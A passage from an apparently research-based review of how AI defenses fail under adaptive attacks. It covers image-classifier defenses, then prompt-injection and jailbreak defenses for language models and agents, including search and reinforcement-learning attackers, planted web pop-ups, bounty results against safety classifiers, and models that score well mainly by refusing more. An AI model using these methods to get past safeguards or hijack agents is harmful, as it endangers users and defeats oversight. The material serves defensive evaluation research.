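Here x is the pixel value and l is the number of levels. The ramp rises steadily once x passes the threshold, so it has a slope. Its gradient is slightly wrong, but it points in a useful direction often enough for PGD to work over many steps. Accuracy fell from 80% to 30% for the model with adversarial training and from 50% to 0% for the model without it.

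The remaining accuracy of 30% was lower than the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model kept without the encoding. The encoding had made the model less robust because the attack used in training was too weak to find the images that would fool the model.

### Thirteen more in 2020

By 2020 most designers knew that they should try adaptive attacks, which are designed against the finished defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defenses from three leading conferences and broke all of them. They say that almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, although they also identify three that had not. Their attacks needed no new techniques, but different defenses required different combinations of existing ones, and no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

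Xiao and colleagues designed a defense to destroy gradients. At each layer of the network, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, a rule called k-winners-take-all. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, and the model's loss then jumps. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined the rule with adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps where the designers had used 40. The loss went up and down erratically, and the attack seemed to find damaging pictures only by chance. They then plotted the loss close to individual pictures and found small flat areas separated by sudden jumps. The gradient at a point described only the flat area around it. So they averaged over a wider region:

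g(x) = average over random δ of [gradient of the loss at x + δ and at x − δ]

Each estimate used 20,000 random changes, with a typical size equal to the attack's limit of 8/255. Averaging smoothed out the jumps and showed which way the loss rose overall. After 100 steps in the estimated directions, accuracy was 0.16%.

Much simpler changes broke another defense. Pang and colleagues had trained a group of networks to disagree about the wrong answers and tested the group against a long list of attacks. Three of those attacks were PGD and two close variants, each run for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues made the steps three times larger, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. With 250 steps it was 10%, and with three random starts it was 7%. They then added an attack that starts from a badly distorted picture and works back toward the original, and repeated runs brought accuracy to 0%. Testing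 against many attacks had done little to prevent error because the main ones failed for the same reason.

Attackers had to understand how the detector by Roth and colleagues works in order to break it. The detector adds random noise to a picture and flags the picture if the classifier's scores change in an unusual way. Standard attacks produce pictures that the classifier either labels with abnormal confidence or places right at the border between two classes, and the detector can flag both kinds when it adds noise. Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks.

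Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary picture from a different class and searched for a change that gave the attacked picture the same scores as that one. They also averaged over the noise that the detector would add. The classifier then got every attacked picture wrong, and the detector flagged none of them, even though it flagged some clean pictures. Attacks designed only to cause mistakes aren't designed to match the scores of a normal picture, so a longer list of such attacks might never have revealed the problem.

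### Two later defenses

Diffusion-based purification became popular in 2022. The defender adds random noise to a picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it, hoping to remove the attacker's change as well. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie et al., 2022) presented the method as a defense against unseen threats because it does not train on any attack, and reported about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) used an attack that computed gradients through a shortened version of the purification and averaged them over its random noise. Within the same perturbation set, accuracy fell below 50%. Despite this large loss, purification kept far more of its accuracy than most of the defenses broken in 2018 and 2020.

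*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defense that seemed to match the best adversarially trained models without adversarial training. It gives the classifier several copies of a picture at once, at different resolutions and with random noise, shifts and color changes. It then combines predictions from several layers of the network using a rule called CrossMax. For each class, CrossMax adjusts the layers' scores to a common scale and takes one below the highest, such as the third highest, so that an attacker cannot succeed just by making one layer's score very high.

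Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adding adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%. They also found that attacks on the model produced changes a person could interpret, such as features of the wrong class, which many researchers took as a sign of real robustness.

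In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues retrained the defense with its public code and strengthened the attack one step at a time.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
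| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Using the more effective of this attack and a second adaptive one on each picture reduced accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%. Before the final tuning, the largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a copy of the defense without CrossMax, which had been hiding the useful gradients, and then running the resulting pictures through the real defense. The test used only 100 pictures, so the CIFAR-10 figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 19%, but even the upper end is far below 61.8%.

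The first version of this re-evaluation was wrong because its attack could exceed the limit on pixel changes, as Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After 20 stages, a pixel could have changed by up to 160/255, which is 20 times the limit. Zhang and colleagues thanked Fort for finding the error, and the table gives their corrected results.

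Fort maintains that the defense keeps "non-trivial robustness" when attacks respect the limit. The corrected figures are above zero but do not support the original ones. Zhang and colleagues could not test the versions with the highest reported accuracy, which combined the method with adversarial training, because neither the models nor their training code was public. The claims of 78% and 51% therefore remain unconfirmed. The method alone has an accuracy of roughly 11% and 14%.

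### The defense that lasted

Adversarial training has held up much better. Athalye and colleagues studied two defenses that used it without obfuscated gradients, and they could not lower the accuracy claimed for either. The first was the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, whose accuracy later fell by only three points under Croce and Hein's AutoAttack. For the second, Na and colleagues had claimed only about 16% accuracy at a smaller perturbation limit, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. In their paper on the 2024 defense, Zhang and colleagues still named adversarial training as the exception among defenses without proofs.

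The contrast is clearest among defenses tested on the same pictures with nearly the same limit. The table below adds three defenses to those already described. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, moves each picture toward a nearby one to which an image generator assigns a higher probability. A defense by Verma and Swami uses many networks that each produce a yes-or-no output and combines the outputs as an error-correcting code. Mixup inference, by Pang and colleagues, blends the picture with others chosen at random and averages the classifier's outputs.

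| CIFAR-10 defense, L-infinity limit of about 8/255 | Earlier accuracy | Later accuracy | What the later attack changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Used a ramp for the missing slope |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 61.8% | 10.9% | Attacked a copy without CrossMax |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Removed unstable calculations |
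| Mixup inference on an adversarially trained model | About 57% | 43.9% | Followed gradients through the blending |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Averaged gradients over a region |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.0% | Ran AutoAttack |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Approximated the missing gradient |

The rank correlation between the two columns of accuracy is 0.11, so the earlier score barely predicted which of these seven defenses would do best later. The model with the second-lowest earlier accuracy had the highest later accuracy. These results show that a high score can mean the test was weak, but seven defenses with convenient published figures are not a suitable sample for estimating a general correlation.

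Mixup inference separates the two explanations within one system. The underlying adversarially trained model kept 42.5% accuracy without blending. Blending appeared to add about 14 points, even in a test that its designers considered adaptive. After Tramèr and colleagues attacked through the blending step, only 1.4 of those points remained, while the accuracy from adversarial training survived.

Adversarial training probably holds up because the defender has already run a strong search against the model thousands of times during training, and the model does not depend on blocking that search. A later attacker with a somewhat better search then finds only a few more damaging images. This would also explain the failures of thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all. Both included adversarial training, but gradients through those defenses were so poor that the training attack missed most of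 the damaging images.

The good record applies only to the perturbation set used in training. A tester could have trusted such a model's L-infinity score for years and still badly misjudged its robustness to a new kind of change, such as the rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues tried.

### How far the record supports a general conclusion

People who re-examine defenses tend to pick the ones they suspect, and failed attacks are much harder to publish than successful ones. A list of famous breaks therefore overstates how often defenses fail. Some studies are less affected by this bias. Athalye and colleagues covered every defense of the relevant type at ICLR 2018, and Athalye and Carlini covered both white-box defenses at CVPR 2018.

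Of the eleven cases in these two studies, eight were broken completely and one partly. The two adversarially trained defenses were not broken. If the eleven were a random sample of published defenses from that period, the share that would be broken at least partly would lie between about 48% and 98%. One of the nine broken cases was a method for studying adversarial examples. Its authors had not proposed it as a defense, though they had argued that it could detect attacks robustly.

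Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses for a different purpose. Each had to have passed review at a leading conference and illustrate a distinct idea, and if they expected two defenses to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported every defense they initially selected, so they did not leave out any that they failed to break. If the thirteen had been a random sample, breaking all of them would imply with 95% confidence that at least 79% of such defenses could be broken. Because the sample was not random, the real share could be lower.

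Large drops were less common in Croce and Hein's larger collection, where only 13 of 49 models lost more than 10 percentage points. These losses are minimums because AutoAttack is static, but they suggest that many original scores were moderately too high and a minority were far too high.

Apart from the doubled limit in the second competition, all the re-evaluations described here used the perturbation sets that the defenses were claimed to resist. None of the broken defenses had first scored well on a suite of new distortions such as ImageNet-UA. The record therefore contains no direct test of whether resistance to Snow and Elastic predicts resistance to distortions invented later.

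The record of broken image defenses does bear on held-out attack suites in two ways. First, a new attacker can use an old kind of change, so a model that can be fooled by changes within the familiar L-infinity set is not robust to new adversaries, whatever it scores on unusual distortions. Second, obfuscated gradients could raise a defense's score on ImageNet-UA without making the model more robust, as PGD's weak search may have done for DINOv2.

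A better fixed suite would help more with some defenses than with others. Ordinary PGD on the full system broke the 2017 denoiser, and longer runs with larger steps caused most of the accuracy loss in Pang and colleagues' group of networks. A fixed suite can include both precautions. But breaking Roth and colleagues' detector required an attack with a different goal, and breaking k-winners-take-all required 20,000 gradient samples at a scale suited to its jagged loss. AutoAttack had been a standard tool for several years by 2024, yet Ensemble everything everywhere still classified 61.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly against it, more than five times the share it classified correctly once attackers had studied the defense.

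## Testing language-model defenses with attackers who adapt

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants something the safeguards forbid, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but someone else has planted instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. Injection matters most for agents, models that act through tools, because a planted instruction can lead an agent to send a file or make a payment. A model can often defeat a jailbreak by refusing, but refusing isn't enough against an injection because the user still needs the original task done.

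Developers usually test for both with a file of prompts that worked on earlier models. If they keep the file out of training, it works as a held-out attack suite. They run every prompt and report the attack success rate, and anyone can repeat the test on another defense. But the prompts stay the same whichever model is tested, while AutoAttack and ImageNet-UA search afresh on each classifier. The test can show that a defense stops those prompts, but not what happens when an attacker sees one fail and tries another.

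### Twelve defenses attacked again

In the largest comparison, *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve recent defenses chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. The original evaluations had used either fixed prompts or general-purpose automated attacks that had small budgets and were not adapted to the defense. Most had reported attack success rates close to zero.

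Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. Each one repeatedly proposes an input, scores the defended system's response, and uses the most promising attempts so far to propose the next input.

- The gradient attacker uses the model's weights to choose which words to change.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that trains on its own results. It gets five tries per session and 32 sessions per test case, and it receives the method section of the paper that describes the defense.
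- The search attacker uses one language model to rewrite earlier attempts and another to rate the results from 1 to 10. It can query the defended system up to 800 times per test case.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defense with the attacks they expected to work best against it. They used the gradient method on only one defense because they consider such methods still unreliable for text.

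| How the defense works | Defense | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on earlier attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters text with a separate detector | Protect AI | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 94% |
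| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Over 80% |
| | MELON | 95% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching show the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks most clearly. Nasr and colleagues tested both defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as managing a calendar while reading planted instructions. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Circuit Breakers, whose designers had trained it on earlier jailbreaks, failed on every request once the attacker could learn from its responses.

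The 1% figure comes from testing Spotlighting on a model already trained against injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same fixed attack got past Spotlighting 28% of the time, so the 1% figure alone would lead readers to overestimate what Spotlighting itself contributed.

The results for MELON separate the effect of feedback from the effect of knowing the defense's design. With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. A search that used the results of its earlier attempts but no information about MELON reached 76%, and one that also used MELON's design reached 95%. Most of the increase came from feedback, so keeping the design secret would have helped only a little.

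As a group, people did better than the automated search. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69% and the fixed attack on none. The comparison favors people, because hundreds of them could try a scenario while the search had one run. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two succeeded on fewer than the search did.

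### The attacker's budget

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defense, not how many resources it would take. They argue that a defense isn't secure if a few days of computing can defeat it. But a company that limits queries or closes suspicious accounts may care a great deal about how many resources an attack needs.

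Their own data suggest that a successful attack often takes few queries. Successful searches on Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 14 queries against Spotlighting and 46 against PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini, the medians ranged from 38 to 110. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. A limit of ten queries would have stopped at least half of the successful searches for every combination of model and defense they tabulated, but a limit of 200 would have stopped few.

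An attacker's success depends as much on feedback as on the number of queries. When the search attacked a filter, it had access to the filter's confidence score, which a deployed system can hide. Someone who plants text on a web page may never learn what a stranger's agent did with it. Such an attacker would have to develop attacks on their own account or on a similar system. Query limits protect a deployed agent only if those attacks don't work against it.

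The twelve defenses also don't include the type most likely to withstand attack, systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material so that a planted instruction cannot change the plan. Nasr and colleagues skipped these systems because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such defenses suit a limited range of tasks and make agents noticeably less useful.

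### Whether static scores rank defenses correctly

Even if a static score badly understates how often adaptive attackers succeed, it could still show which defense is better. Nasr and colleagues published enough detail to check this. The table gives the success rates of AgentDojo's fixed attack and the adaptive search on two underlying models.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
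|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On Gemini, the fixed attack and the adaptive search ranked the seven defenses in roughly the same order. The rank correlation between their success rates was 0.74, although with only seven defenses even that could be chance. The correlation was only 0.20 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.34 on the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. It can't be calculated for GPT-5 Mini because the fixed attack never worked, even with no defense. From those eight scores of 0%, a tester could not have known that the adaptive search's success rates ranged from 47% to 81%.

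*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven existing defenses on two smaller models. For each defense, it reports the success rates of the most successful fixed attack and the most successful of six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across the defenses was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. For PIGuard, one of the seven defenses, the rate rose from 5.7% to 50%.

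These pairs of rates are not directly comparable. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks required too many resources to run on all of them, so they ran on 40. The researchers chose those 40 from cases in which simple fixed attacks had already beaten the undefended model. PIGuard's 5.7% fixed-attack rate corresponds to 24 failures out of 420. If all 24 were among the 40 chosen cases, the fixed attack's success rate on that subset would have been 60%, higher than the adaptive rate of 50%. That is unlikely, but the size of the gap does depend partly on which cases the researchers picked. The 50% is also imprecise because it comes from only 40 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

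Comparing the defenses' rankings is fairer, since all seven faced the same 420 cases and then the same 40. PIGuard ranked best against the fixed attacks, with an average attack success rate of 3.3%, but worst against the adaptive attacks, with 33.8%, about the same as having no defense. The rank correlation between the two averages is 0.11 on Qwen3-4B and −0.07 on Llama 3.1 8B. PIGuard had done comparatively well against Nasr and colleagues' search, so its ranking also depends on the attack and the underlying model.

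He and colleagues also built their own defense, which trains an agent to check whether each action follows from the user's request. The agent trains on varied attacks that another model generates. Held-out static attacks were more useful for comparing versions of this one defense.

| Version | Success of held-out fixed attacks | Success of one adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on fixed attacks only | 26.0% | 50.0% |
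| Trained on generated attacks | 4.2% | 17.5% |
| Full method | 2.9% | 7.5% |

The fixed attacks ranked the three versions correctly, which is what a developer needs when choosing among them. But the change from the second version to the third made little difference on the fixed attacks, while it cut the adaptive attack's success rate by more than half. The final adaptive success rate of 7.5% is 3 cases out of 40, so the true rate could be as high as about 20%. The figure also comes from the defense's designers, who allowed the adaptive attack 200 queries per case, a quarter of the limit in the study of twelve defenses.

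### How much adaptation added for web agents

An adaptive attack may succeed because it adapts or just because it is new. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities on web-browsing agents. The researchers built 360 fixed pages with misleading pop-ups, half for agents that see only screenshots and half for agents that also read the page's code. They ran the defenses on these pages, then let an automated attacker revise each page using up to ten rounds of feedback from the defense.

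The revised pages succeeded about 92% of the time against both kinds of agent. Before any adaptation, the fixed pages had already succeeded about 81% of the time on average against defended agents that read code and 78% against those that see only screenshots. Several of the same defenses had kept attack success close to 0% on an older benchmark, whose pop-ups state their purpose openly, so a new fixed suite was enough to expose their weakness.

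Adapting the attacks raised their success rates most against the few defenses that had resisted the new pages, so the best scores on fixed pages were the least reliable. SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, had limited attack success to 15.9% and 24.3% on the two kinds of agent, but adaptation raised the rates to 80.6% and 78.3%. On screenshot-only agents, attack success rose from 36.9% to 69.8% against a defense that gives the agent examples of careful reasoning, and from 60.9% to 88.3% against one that compares each action with the user's task. In almost all other cases, fixed pages already succeeded at least 87% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

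Zhang and colleagues also took pages they had tuned against one model and showed them, without further queries, to agents running on two others. Averaged over the defenses, these pages still succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time. An attacker who can practice on one agent may therefore need no queries on another that uses the same defense, so limiting queries to the second agent may not protect it.

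Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages. The attacks' success rate on the fixed pages fell from 87.0% and 91.5% on the two kinds of agent to 0% on both. But the detector's false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to between 39% and 77%. It had largely learned to flag pop-ups, and the 0% was measured on a suite that was no longer held out.

### Refusing and being robust

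A model can also get a good score by answering fewer requests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested models from Anthropic with 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful. Fixed disguises such as encodings worked in at most 0.2% of attempts, while an adaptive search worked on 5% to 9% of requests.

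The denominators differ here as well. Each request was tried in six fixed disguises, and each disguise counted as a separate attempt. The 80 successes against Claude Opus 4.8 are 0.17% of attempts, but could be as much as 1% of requests if each one came from a different request. The adaptive search still succeeded on 8.5% of requests, at least eight times the rate for the fixed disguises.

The search's raw success rate was 5.0% against Claude Fable 5 and 8.5% against Opus 4.8. But Fable 5 returned text for only 56% of the adversarial prompts in the main comparison, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among prompts that drew a reply, the success rates were nearly the same, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under this attack came mostly from refusing more often.

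For someone worried only about harm, not answering is as good as any other defense. But a score that depends on not answering would get worse if a developer later made the model more willing to answer. Users also need the agent to complete ordinary tasks. In the study of twelve defenses, PIGuard was the most resistant on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it reduced the share of those tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

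### Classifiers under paid attack

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have done much better under open attack. These separate models monitor a conversation and block it if it turns to prohibited subjects such as chemical weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules, then paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions.

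In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first bounty. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that got the model to answer ten questions. Participants knew how the system was built and could revise a submission once after learning which answers had passed. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417, and submitted 113 reports. No reported strategy produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for deployment.

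An improved version of the classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts made with methods they had kept out of the training data. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. No single method of disguise got answers to all ten test questions, and Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the system would also stop universal jailbreaks.

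A public challenge with eight questions soon tested that prediction. From February 3 to 10, 2025, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams earned a total of $55,000 and that one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to its post *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

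By January 2026, researchers had tested several later designs. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared how four systems held up against paid attackers. They counted a breach as high-risk if one strategy got the system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and as universal if it got answers to all eight.

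| System | Attempts | High-risk breaches | Universal jailbreaks found by paid participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the production version, attackers found one high-risk breach, which took 30 hours to find. The system refused only 0.05% of real traffic, so unlike the 2025 prototype, it did not achieve its robustness by refusing many requests.

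The evidence that it is more robust than the earlier systems is weaker than the table suggests. At the first system's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk breaches on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and payments also changed between rounds. The zero in the last column understates the risk for the two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues note that expert attackers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

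The rate of one breach in 198,000 attempts isn't directly comparable to a success rate above 90%, because the two figures count different things. Nasr and colleagues counted a test case as lost if any of up to 800 queries succeeded, while the bounty figures divide breaches by all attempts. If a single universal jailbreak counts as failure, three of the four classifier systems failed. The attackers' goals also differ, since a universal jailbreak must get detailed answers to eight questions, while an injection needs to trigger only one action. The classifiers did make success rare and slow, which is very useful to a company that can watch for repeated attempts and patch the breaches it finds.

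### What the classifiers' static scores had forecast

The 4.4% score correctly indicated that most attempts would fail, but an average of this kind could not have predicted the universal jailbreak. If each question had an independent 4.4% chance of being answered, one strategy would succeed on all eight about once in 70 billion tries. In practice, a strategy that works on one question is much more likely to work on the next. Universal jailbreaks depend on how strongly those successes are correlated, which the average doesn't measure.

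Sharma and colleagues checked directly whether any one method got answers to every question, but they could check only methods they already had. Their held-out attempts were also not entirely separate from the design, because the researchers set the blocking thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in the larger collection that included those attempts.

For the later systems, Cunningham and colleagues used a better static test. They collected about 7,000 exchanges from paid attackers and kept only those from attackers whose work was not in the training data. Holding out whole attackers tests whether a defense works against an unfamiliar attacker's style, which is closer to the real problem than holding out individual prompts. Combining a separate classifier with a detector that needs little compute and reads the protected model's internal signals performed best in these tests. The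 production system uses that combination and had the lowest breach rate when paid attackers tried to break it.

The static scores therefore predicted the direction of the result, although one breach is too little evidence to confirm that the new design is better. Cunningham and colleagues also tuned the balance between the two detectors on the same exchanges they used to score it. The people who wrote those exchanges were attacking earlier systems, so they had no chance to change their approach after the new one blocked an attempt.

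## Judging whether a new attack is a variation on old ones

The best argument for held-out suites is that even attackers who adapt in ways nobody can list in advance still work from a limited stock of ideas, such as claiming authority, inventing a fictional setting or encoding a request. If later attacks mostly recombine these ideas, a broad enough suite already contains their ingredients. A good score would then be evidence about future robustness even if the attacks aren't exchangeable, because an attacker who picks the most damaging method still has to build it from known parts.

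Two papers make it plausible that many new attacks are variations on old ones. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which turns published jailbreaks into runnable code, notes that attacks change rapidly but often appear as lightweight variants of a prompt or program. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) examines the model's internal activity and reports that a correction derived from one class of jailbreaks also weakened classes with quite different content. It also found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduced the model's internal signal that a request was harmful. If many jailbreaks work by suppressing the same signal, resistance to some of them should carry over to others, including new ones.

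### Building a dictionary of jailbreak skills

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested the argument on published attacks. They hypothesized that new jailbreaks largely recombine "adversarial skills" from earlier ones. A skill is a single tactic, such as giving a harmful request an academic pretext, and one attack can combine several.

The researchers collected 32 jailbreak papers from November 2022 to November 2024 and split the attacks at August 15, 2024. An automated pipeline extracted 16,901 skills from the papers. The researchers compressed only the skills from the earlier attacks into a dictionary of about 397 basic skills, or primitives, and used language models to write a readable description of each.

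They then expressed each skill from the later attacks as a weighted mix of primitives:

new skill ≈ w₁ × primitive₁ + w₂ × primitive₂ + … + w₃₉₇ × primitive₃₉₇

The method sets nearly all the weights to zero, and on average five to seven primitives were enough to explain a later skill. The small number matters because a mix of all 397 could resemble many things that have little to do with any one of them. The researchers also scored how well the mixes explained the later skills as the dictionary covered more of the earlier attacks. The score rose and then leveled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, according to the project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, which doesn't give the scale. Dabas and colleagues take the plateau as a sign that new attacks contain less and less that is new.

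Splitting by date makes this a better test than a random split, which would put variants of the same attack on both sides. But the later period lasted only about three months. People who published attacks in autumn 2024 had probably read the earlier papers and were attacking similar models, so the result is weak evidence about attacks developed several years later.

The result also depends on how broadly the pipeline describes a skill. A primitive as general as "misleads the model about the purpose of a request" would fit almost every jailbreak. Running the same dictionary on tactics that are not attacks, such as ordinary sales techniques, would be a useful control. If the dictionary explained those nearly as well, a high score for new jailbreaks would be weak evidence that they are variations on old ones.

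Even a complete list of primitives leaves far too many combinations to test. There are about 80 billion ways to choose five primitives out of 397 and about 290 trillion ways to choose seven. A model that resists each primitive alone may still fail against a mixture. Dabas and colleagues found that training on single tactics was not enough against complex attacks, and that the model also had to train on deeper combinations.

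They therefore built a defense, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), which trains a model on harmful requests rewritten with many combinations of skill primitives. On two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B, ASCoT reduced harmful answers to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several turns, and the models still refused few harmless requests. One ASCoT-trained model resisted most attack families better than OpenAI's o4-mini and refused harmless requests at a similar rate. Covering more skills improved robustness in a way that adding more data alone did not.

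These attacks were new to the defense, but the people who wrote them had never seen it. The project page reports no test in which an attacker studied an ASCoT-trained model, or learned from its answers, before choosing a combination. The published results therefore support predictions only about attackers who don't tailor their attacks to ASCoT.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) provides an example of the missing test, using reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker from scratch against each model. Against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B, fixed jailbreak templates succeeded 12.2% of the time and the trained attacker 94%. After the model was trained with either of the two defensive methods compared, a newly trained attacker succeeded only 1% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 6%. However, an attacker that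 learns from its successes learns little if it almost never succeeds, so one with a different starting point or training method might still get past the defenses.

### A detector tested in date order

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measured how quickly new jailbreaks diverge from earlier ones. Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on only the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

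The unchanged detector still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks at the end, which is fairly good evidence for recombination. The researchers then retrained the detector every week on its own predictions, without new human labels. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. This kind of retraining works only if new jailbreaks resemble old ones closely enough for the detector to label most of them correctly.

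Some attacks were too different from known ones for the first method to catch, so Piet and colleagues built a second. It attaches a suspected jailbreak to questions known to be harmful and checks whether a model answers them. This method missed more attacks overall but was better at catching unfamiliar ones, such as text strings generated by computer search.

The slow drift may not last once attackers respond to the detector. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about it or don't try to evade it. They also used only human-written jailbreaks that work in a single message and with many requests. For part of the data, they simulated traffic by sampling jailbreaks from a website according to how many votes each had received.

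### New attacks made entirely of known parts

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, wrote a program whose attacks on image classifiers are all recombinations of existing parts. For each defense, it assembles an attack from search algorithms with their settings, loss functions, and changes to a copy of the model that make it easier to attack, such as removing a layer or replacing a step that blocks gradients.

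The program first runs a default attack on many altered copies of the model and keeps the most useful copy. It then builds a sequence of attacks, choosing each for the images on which the earlier ones failed. Every resulting image must still fool the original model.

Yao and colleagues ran the program on 24 defenses and compared it with the fixed AutoAttack package. On 10 defenses, the program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples. On the other 14, it was about as strong or slightly stronger, so the fixed package was a good guide for those defenses.

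Yao and colleagues' parts list included AutoAttack's search methods. An expert could have described each of the 10 stronger attacks entirely with published techniques, yet AutoAttack, a fixed package, had missed many of the adversarial images those attacks found. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded from breaking thirteen defenses that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Yao and colleagues automated part of the work, the trial and error of fitting known parts to a new defense, but left people to invent new parts.

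### The cyclic attack in Go

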